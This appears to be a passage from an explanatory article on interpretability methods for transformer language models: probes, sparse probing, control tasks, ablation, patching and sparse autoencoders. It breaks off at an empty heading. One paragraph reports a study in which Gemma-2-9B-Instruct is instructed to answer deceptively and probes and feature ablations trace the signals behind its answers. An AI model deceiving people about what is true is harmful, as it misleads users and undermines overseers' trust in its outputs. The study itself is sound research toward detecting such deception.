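# Sparse features for logical operations, causal chains and factual recall in transformer language models

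## How a transformer holds information, and what counts as finding a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers design the training process but don't choose what the model learns, which is stored in billions of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Much of the work is a search for features, which are neurons or directions inside the model that each respond to one property of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

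Researchers have looked for the features behind applying logical operations such as negation, following chains of inference or of cause and effect, and recalling facts. These tasks seem to require more than word matching. But arguments tend to contain the word "therefore" and explanations the word "because", so a unit that responds to the word can easily be mistaken for one that responds to the reasoning.

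### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An embedding has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

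h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect later layers only through what they add to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

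Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a weight a(i,j) for each position j up to and including i, and the weights sum to 1. It then adds the sum of a(i,j) · x(j) · W over these positions to the stream at i, where x(j) is the stream at position j and W is a matrix learned in training. The weights determine how much the head takes from each position, while W determines what information it copies. In "Anna thanked Tom because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Anna" and copy information about that name.

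The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons, typically four for each entry in the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each neuron does. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron scales its own output vector by this activation and adds it to the stream. The input vector thus acts as a pattern detector that determines how much of the output vector is added.

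After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product with the vector for "Paris" is the score, or logit, of "Paris". A function called softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, so a researcher can compute how much any single head or neuron directly added to the score of "Paris". (These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic but not the picture.)

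### Concepts as directions

The word "activation" also covers any intermediate vector that the model computes. Single neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts in these vectors, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. There is even less reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, and change the entries without changing the model's behaviour. This argument doesn't apply to MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would generally change what the model does.

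The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction. Under this linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

where each weight α says how strongly its concept is present. If d has length 1, the dot product h·d gives an estimate of that strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that such a format suits the architecture, since the first thing a neuron does with its input is to take a dot product, and so it can pick out a direction in one step.

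The hypothesis has a strong form, in which every concept has a direction, and a weak form, in which some do. Evidence supports only the weak form. Some models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions rather than a single direction. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Most papers use the word loosely, for any unit that the researchers take to represent one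 property, though that interpretation is a hypothesis. The unit may be a neuron, one of the few neurons that a sparse probe selects, or a direction from the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works and what it costs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the arrangement as a worked example. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

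d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. This is the interference, or how much one feature shows up in another's reading. The table gives the readings when different features are present at strength 1.

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
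| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, both readings drop to half their true value. With all three, the arrows cancel and the vector is the same as for an empty text, so no method could recover the features. The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

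Training can find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31. This interference is positive, so a ReLU removes it only if the network first subtracts a small threshold.

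Large models have room for far more directions. In a plane, three directions cannot all overlap by less than 0.5, but the number of directions that can keep their overlaps below any fixed small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Large models also have to fit the outputs of many neurons into the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write to it. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are enough dimensions.

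### Steering, ablation and activation patching

A unit may respond to certain texts without affecting the model's output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change an activation partway through a run and let the rest of the computation proceed. They do this in three main ways.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the vector at a chosen layer and position, and α sets the strength. A common way to obtain d is to average the activations over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. If adding d shifts the output towards the property, the direction can influence the model. It is less certain that the model relies on this direction in ordinary use, because a large α may work through a route that normal text never takes. Overlap between features makes this harder to judge, since adding d₁ at strength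 1 in the three-arrow example also lowers the readings for the other two features by 0.5 each.

Ablation takes something away. The version that projects out a direction of length 1 is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

after which the reading along d is exactly zero. This too can damage the neighbours. Suppose that only feature 2 is present, so that h = (−0.5, 0.87), and a researcher projects out d₁. The result is (0, 0.87), and the reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75 although feature 1 was never there. With a sparse autoencoder one can subtract only what the dictionary attributes to the feature, its activation times its direction, which is nothing at all when the feature is inactive. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablate features in this way. Other researchers set a whole neuron or head to zero, or to its average value.

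Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the second, saves the activation of some component S, then runs the first with the saved value in place of S's own. The effect is

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If M is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and −2 after the patch, the effect is 6, and the patch has carried over 6 of the 8 points that separate the prompts, or 75%.

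Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, while patching tests whether the component carries enough information to change the answer. An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a component is idle, since for many behaviours another component may supply the same information. Severe enough damage will change almost any model's answers, so a large effect needs a comparison with ablating the same number of random directions or features, and a check that the model still produces sensible text.

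### Presence, specificity and use

A paper that reports a feature for some property may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

Presence means that the information is somewhere in the activations. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. This test is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. A probe may also just memorise which words go with which label. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. They give words random labels and measure how much better the probe does on the real ones. Failure is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe would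 recover from the same activations.

Specificity means that a unit responds to the property itself and not to something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can test this by finding or writing texts that contain one without the other. Use means that the model relies on the unit to produce the behaviour in question, and testing this requires an intervention. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) aimed to show both for the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They wanted to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output to match. Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels, the last of which is an explanation that can predict the results of new interventions.

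An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose a researcher is looking for a unit that represents logical inference and finds a neuron that fires only on the word "therefore". The researcher collects 100 passages that argue for a conclusion and 100 that do not. "Therefore" occurs in 60 of the first group and 5 of the second. A probe that labels a passage "inference" when the neuron fires, and "no inference" otherwise, is right on 60 + 95 of the 200 passages, or 77.5%, against 50% for guessing. The neuron therefore contains information about inference.

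The label "logical inference" fails on specificity if the neuron doesn't fire when an edit replaces "therefore" with "so" or "it follows that", which leaves the argument intact, but does fire when an edit adds "therefore" to a shopping list. The label fails on use if the model completes syllogisms just as well after the researcher ablates the neuron. Ablation may still have another effect, such as making a comma after "therefore" less likely, so a claim of use has to specify what the unit is used for. A label can fail on specificity without failing on use. For example, a model might use the word "therefore" as a shortcut when it judges arguments. Ablating the neuron would then change its judgments, but the label "logical inference" would still be wrong.

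Tiwari and colleagues compared the information present in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations with the information the model uses. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and used a probe that predicts from its activations whether a statement is true. They then ranked sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to the feature. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, with shared features flipping 12% and probe-only features 8.5%. In this one task,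 the features that matched the probe were a poor but not useless guide to what the model used.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* found middle-layer activations that flipped the answer when patched, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

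### Two meanings of "causal chain"

Research on reasoning uses "causal chain" in two unrelated senses. One is a series of steps in the model's own computation, where one activation causes a later one, which then causes the output. For example, the answer to the two-hop question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" depends on a fact the question leaves out, that Dallas is in Texas. A model might first form an activation that represents Texas and then use it to reach "Austin", or it might go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" by a learned association. Researchers can distinguish these two routes only by intervening on the activations.

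The other kind of causal chain is a series of causes and effects that a text describes. For example, frost kills the blossom, so the orchard bears no fruit, and the grower sells the land. A feature for this kind of chain would respond to the relation between the events, whatever words express it.

A causal chain described in a text and a chain of steps in the model's computation can each occur without the other. The Dallas question describes no causes, but answering it may take two computational steps. The frost story has three causal links, but a model could continue it by drawing on similar stories from training, without representing any link as a cause. The word "causal" is also ambiguous when it describes a single feature. It can mean that ablating the feature changes the output, which could be true of a feature for the colour red, or that the feature fires on descriptions of cause and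 effect. A feature that fires on every such description may still have no influence on the output.

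## Sparse probes that predict a property from a few units

An ordinary probe can use every unit in a layer, while a sparse probe can use at most k. When k is small, such as 1 or 5, accurate prediction points to particular units that researchers can inspect and ablate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study for language models, and most later work follows a version of its procedure.

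### The procedure

The researcher first collects texts and labels each text or token according to whether it has the property. The examples without the property matter as much as those with it. Suppose the property is being a politician. If the other examples are names of non-politicians, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If they are random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people.

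The researcher then runs the model on the texts and records the activations at one layer. For a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, researchers often average each unit's activation over the passage.

The next step is to choose the units. A layer with 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion different sets of three, so most methods score each neuron separately and keep the k best. One score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on texts with the property and on texts without it. Another is mutual information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A third method trains a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set from a shortlist, but it is practical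 only for small k.

These methods can pick different units. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on texts with the property and 8 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 5, while neuron B averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by the difference in averages puts A first, although B separates the two groups far better. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out this weakness and cite earlier evidence that correcting for scale helps when k is below 32. In a replication of Gurnee and colleagues' setup, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that L1 weights picked better neurons at low k, but the difference in averages generally became the better method between k = 5 and k = 10.

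The researcher then fits a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to the chosen units:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

Here each a is a unit's activation, and the probe predicts the property when the score is above zero. The test texts are separate from those used to fit the probe and choose its units. Among thousands of neurons, a few will match any set of labels by chance, so choosing units on the test texts would inflate the result. For the same reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the selection of units within every training fold when tuning its probes.

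Finally, the researcher repeats this for several values of k and plots performance against k. If the curve is high at k = 1 and then flat, a single unit is enough to predict the property. If it starts low and climbs until k = 50, the information is spread over many units.

A probe may become more accurate as it uses more neurons for several reasons. The property may be in superposition, so that several polysemantic neurons identify it only in combination. It may also be a union of narrower properties. For example, a model might have no neuron for athletes but one each for footballers, baseball players and swimmers. Or it may be an intersection, as when a probe identifies "living female footballer" from separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Gurnee and colleagues note that a researcher can recognise a union because only one of its neurons fires for each athlete,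 but this check doesn't distinguish an intersection from superposition.

### What a good score leaves open

In a set of 1,000 held-out texts, 100 of which have the property, a neuron might fire on 90 of those 100 and on 30 of the other 900.

precision = 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75

recall = 90 / 100 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on relevant texts, and recall is the share of relevant texts on which it fires. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Accuracy would be 96% here, but a neuron that never fired would reach 90%.

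A neuron with an F1 of 0.82 can have much lower precision on ordinary text, where the property may be much rarer. Suppose only 1 text in 1,000 has it. In 100,000 texts, the neuron would fire on 90 of the 100 that have the property and, at the same error rate of 30 in 900, on 3,330 that don't. Precision would drop from 75% to under 3%. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. On a wider range of text, less than half of its firings were on titles. The rest were on section headings.

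The score also does not show what the neuron responds to in the 30 wrong texts. If those texts have something in common, the neuron may represent a broader property than the label. One neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles used as adjectives, so its recall was high and its precision low. Another fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, so as a verb detector it had higher precision than recall. The score does not show whether the model uses the neuron, either.

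### Neurons in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in ten categories, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each term they found many neurons that fired on the phrase and not on other phrases containing one of its words. On a larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. This pattern is expected under superposition. Phrases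 suit superposition well because only one can end at any given token, so two phrases never interfere by occurring together. The sizes of the neurons' input weights and thresholds also suggested that the first quarter of the layers uses superposition much more than the rest.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the phrase test with 1,500 two-word phrases. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on neurons averaged 0.988, but the text on which a chosen neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the phrase. With features from transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, the text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. A neuron can respond to a phrase and still respond more strongly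 to something else, so a probe can be nearly perfect even when it uses a neuron that nobody would name after the phrase.

The neurons most likely to have a single meaning were in the middle layers. Some fired on nearly every token of a passage in French, or of a US patent. One fired on the word "return" only in the programming language Go. To test whether the model used such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, the error rose by only 0.2%. This is strong evidence that the small model used its French neuron, but slight evidence for the large one. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text, and the researchers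 could not rule out rare, unrelated triggers.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound terms, which fits the idea that even small models learn common features and only larger models have room for rare ones. For some simple properties, such as being in capital letters, the smallest models had the sparser representation. A large model may split such a property among neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so no single neuron covers it.

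### Whether the chosen units are the only ones

A sparse probe selects a small set of neurons that is sufficient to predict a property, so if two neurons carry the same information, it needs only one of them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by testing an earlier claim that a few neurons can be used to tell when a model is making up an answer. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never got right. A probe with an L1 penalty then selected 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons, depending on the set of questions.

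The detection result held up, with an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on a set of web searches. The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Of 22 chosen neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unchosen neuron. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled training data, two runs shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons chosen in either run.

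Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to those nine. The nine neurons can therefore detect made-up answers even if the model's signal for such answers is not confined to them.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which check whether a probe has merely memorised its labels. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. If "dog" was labelled "adverb", it kept that label in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only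 by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large MLP can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

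*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that gives the model a learned prompt. The probe reached 74% on the control task's random labels, which would make it unselective, although the paper's other tests had found it the least able to learn a task on its own. The paper attributes this conflict to the control task's assumption that a model's representations can't help with random labels. They can help, because activations encode which word is present and the random labels depend only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure includes the probe's complexity, so a probe that has to memorise its labels scores badly.

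Sparse probes are less able to memorise labels because they have so few weights. A probe on one neuron cannot memorise random labels for thousands of words, but it can still rely on a misleading cue. For example, a probe on a neuron that fires only on "therefore" would do badly on random labels and well on labels for inference, so it would look selective even though the neuron does not represent inference. A control task has to target the specific shortcut a researcher suspects.

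*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position alone cannot explain.

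### Probing with sparse autoencoder features

The k units can also be the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are entries in a large learned dictionary. The SAE rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of these features. If one of them represents the property, a probe should need few examples to find it and should be robust to wrong labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, recognising spam and deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another.

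All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between classes, from dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features. The baseline probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on their top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

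For most comparisons, the researchers asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. On each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

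| Setting | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples with the property | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
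| Shifted test data | Eight datasets, some with translated or altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

One feature shows why shifted data caused problems. It represented the English phrase "living room" rather than the room itself. Its AUC for detecting the phrase was 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire at all on the French for "living room".

Other features scored well for reasons that had little to do with the label. The best single feature for recognising questions about causality had an AUC of 0.947, and it was automatically described as firing on questions, particularly those starting with "Why?". A feature that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Such descriptions can help researchers notice a flawed dataset, but Kantamneni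 and colleagues could have found this flaw without an SAE, because their logistic regression probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over ordinary text.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that SAE probes offered no consistent advantage, but cautioned that their study alone does not settle the value of SAEs as a whole. They repeated every setting except shifted data with Llama-3.1-8B and obtained similar results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in 2025.

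### Replies and later results

A team at Anthropic had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a competing probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they built a stronger baseline.

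Gallifant and colleagues, also in 2025, had reported that probes using all the features at once, with each reduced to on or off, outperformed ordinary probes. The ordinary probes in their comparison used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they differ in features, classifier and baseline as well as in how they combine tokens.

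Readers of the *Takeaways* post raised a more basic objection, that even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe's direction is fitted to the label, while an SAE's features are chosen without knowledge of it. These readers saw the main use of SAEs as finding features that nobody thought to look for, which probing doesn't test. Kantamneni and colleagues accept in their paper that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Another reader thought it unfair to use one layer for every task, because a property may be sparse at some layers and not at others. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat but probably doesn't make much difference.

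Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Current SAEs do worse than logistic regression even when every label corresponds exactly to a real feature, so labels that match no feature can't be the only cause of their deficit. The result doesn't show how a perfect SAE would do.

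SAEs have improved since 2025, but mostly on easier tests. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that changing how the SAE measures its input raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 0.67 to 0.81 on eight datasets from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The new SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also beat earlier ones on SAEBench, but the gain was marginal on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Giving the probe more features helps more reliably. In one comparison on the 113 datasets, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), average AUC rose from 0.79 with one SAE feature to 0.86 with five, so many of these properties do not correspond to a single feature.

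Learned dictionaries may not be necessary for this kind of probing. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared eight transcoders with the models' own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons at each token. On the same 113 tasks, the neurons matched or outperformed the transcoders in every model. The transcoders were consistently better only at detecting two-word phrases.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, deliberately restricted what SAEs could learn. They froze either the dictionary's directions or the patterns that make its features fire at their random starting values, or kept the directions close to random ones, and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A good probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's training has found the features the model uses.

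## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from which it can reconstruct a model's activations. Unlike a sparse probe, it does not need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. After training, researchers work out what each direction responds to. A transcoder learns a similar dictionary for the computation inside an MLP layer, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another.

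### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron MLP layer.

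In the basic design σ is a ReLU, and training lowers the loss

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so features that contribute little end up at zero. The decoder directions keep a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

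Suppose that x = (1, 2) and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, each feature's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and all biases are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
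| Reconstruction | | | (2.32, 3.76) | (1.32, 1.76) | (1.32, 1.76) |

With a plain ReLU, the reconstruction is far too large because C overlaps with A and B, so the same content is counted twice. Training has to adjust the encoder to produce a better code. One candidate is A at 1 and B at 2, which reconstructs x exactly and has an L1 penalty of 3λ. Another is C alone at 2.2, which has a squared error of 0.16 and a penalty of 2.2λ. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.30 and 0.38, so the code with A and B is better. If λ is 0.3, they are 0.90 and 0.82, so C alone is better. The features that an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ. The L1 penalty also shrinks activations. At λ = 0.3, the loss for C alone is lowest at an activation of 2.05, although 2.2 gives a better reconstruction.

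TopK and JumpReLU avoid the shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below the feature's learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. JumpReLU still needs a penalty in training, but the penalty can count active features instead of summing their activations. The two functions give the same results in the table, but they can differ. For x = (2, 3), the value is 3 for B and 3.6 for C, so JumpReLU keeps both while TopK keeps only C. Researchers report the average number of active features per token as L0.

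Some features stop firing during training, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these "dead" features to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. They also deliberately chose a simple encoder, with roughly the form of an MLP layer, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations.

A language model trained to have sparse neurons can still learn neurons with several unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one input, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two unrelated inputs. Next-token training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

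### How a feature gets its label

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no labels. Researchers usually label a feature by running the model over a large body of text and reading the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. They can also take the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with every vector in the unembedding matrix, which shows the words the feature directly promotes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both methods with a feature that fires on a passage about cooking starch and promotes "food", "Foods" and "FOOD". The survey cites evidence that labels based on output words are more promising than labels based on input passages for controlling what a model writes.

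Language models now do much of the feature labelling. One model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages will make the feature fire. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A broad description can score well if the test passages are easy to tell apart.

Feature labels based on example texts can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Judging from example texts alone, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they checked it on all 10,000 additions, they found that it fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had mislabeled it because of the answers in the example texts. Few properties of ordinary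 language can be checked this completely.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) label features from weights alone. They compare a feature's encoder direction with the embeddings of input tokens, and its decoder direction with the unembedding and with the matrices that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. About a quarter of the SAE features in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer", though this fraction depends on cutoffs they set by hand. In ablation tests on Gemma and Llama, removing one of these features changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparable feature without such a group changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

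Other features mainly affect attention. Each test compared removing a feature identified from the weights as steering where a token attends with removing a matched feature. In every test, the first removal changed that attention at least 43 times as much as the second in the median pair. A label based on texts or output words would not describe this role.

### Contrastive selection and Cohen's d

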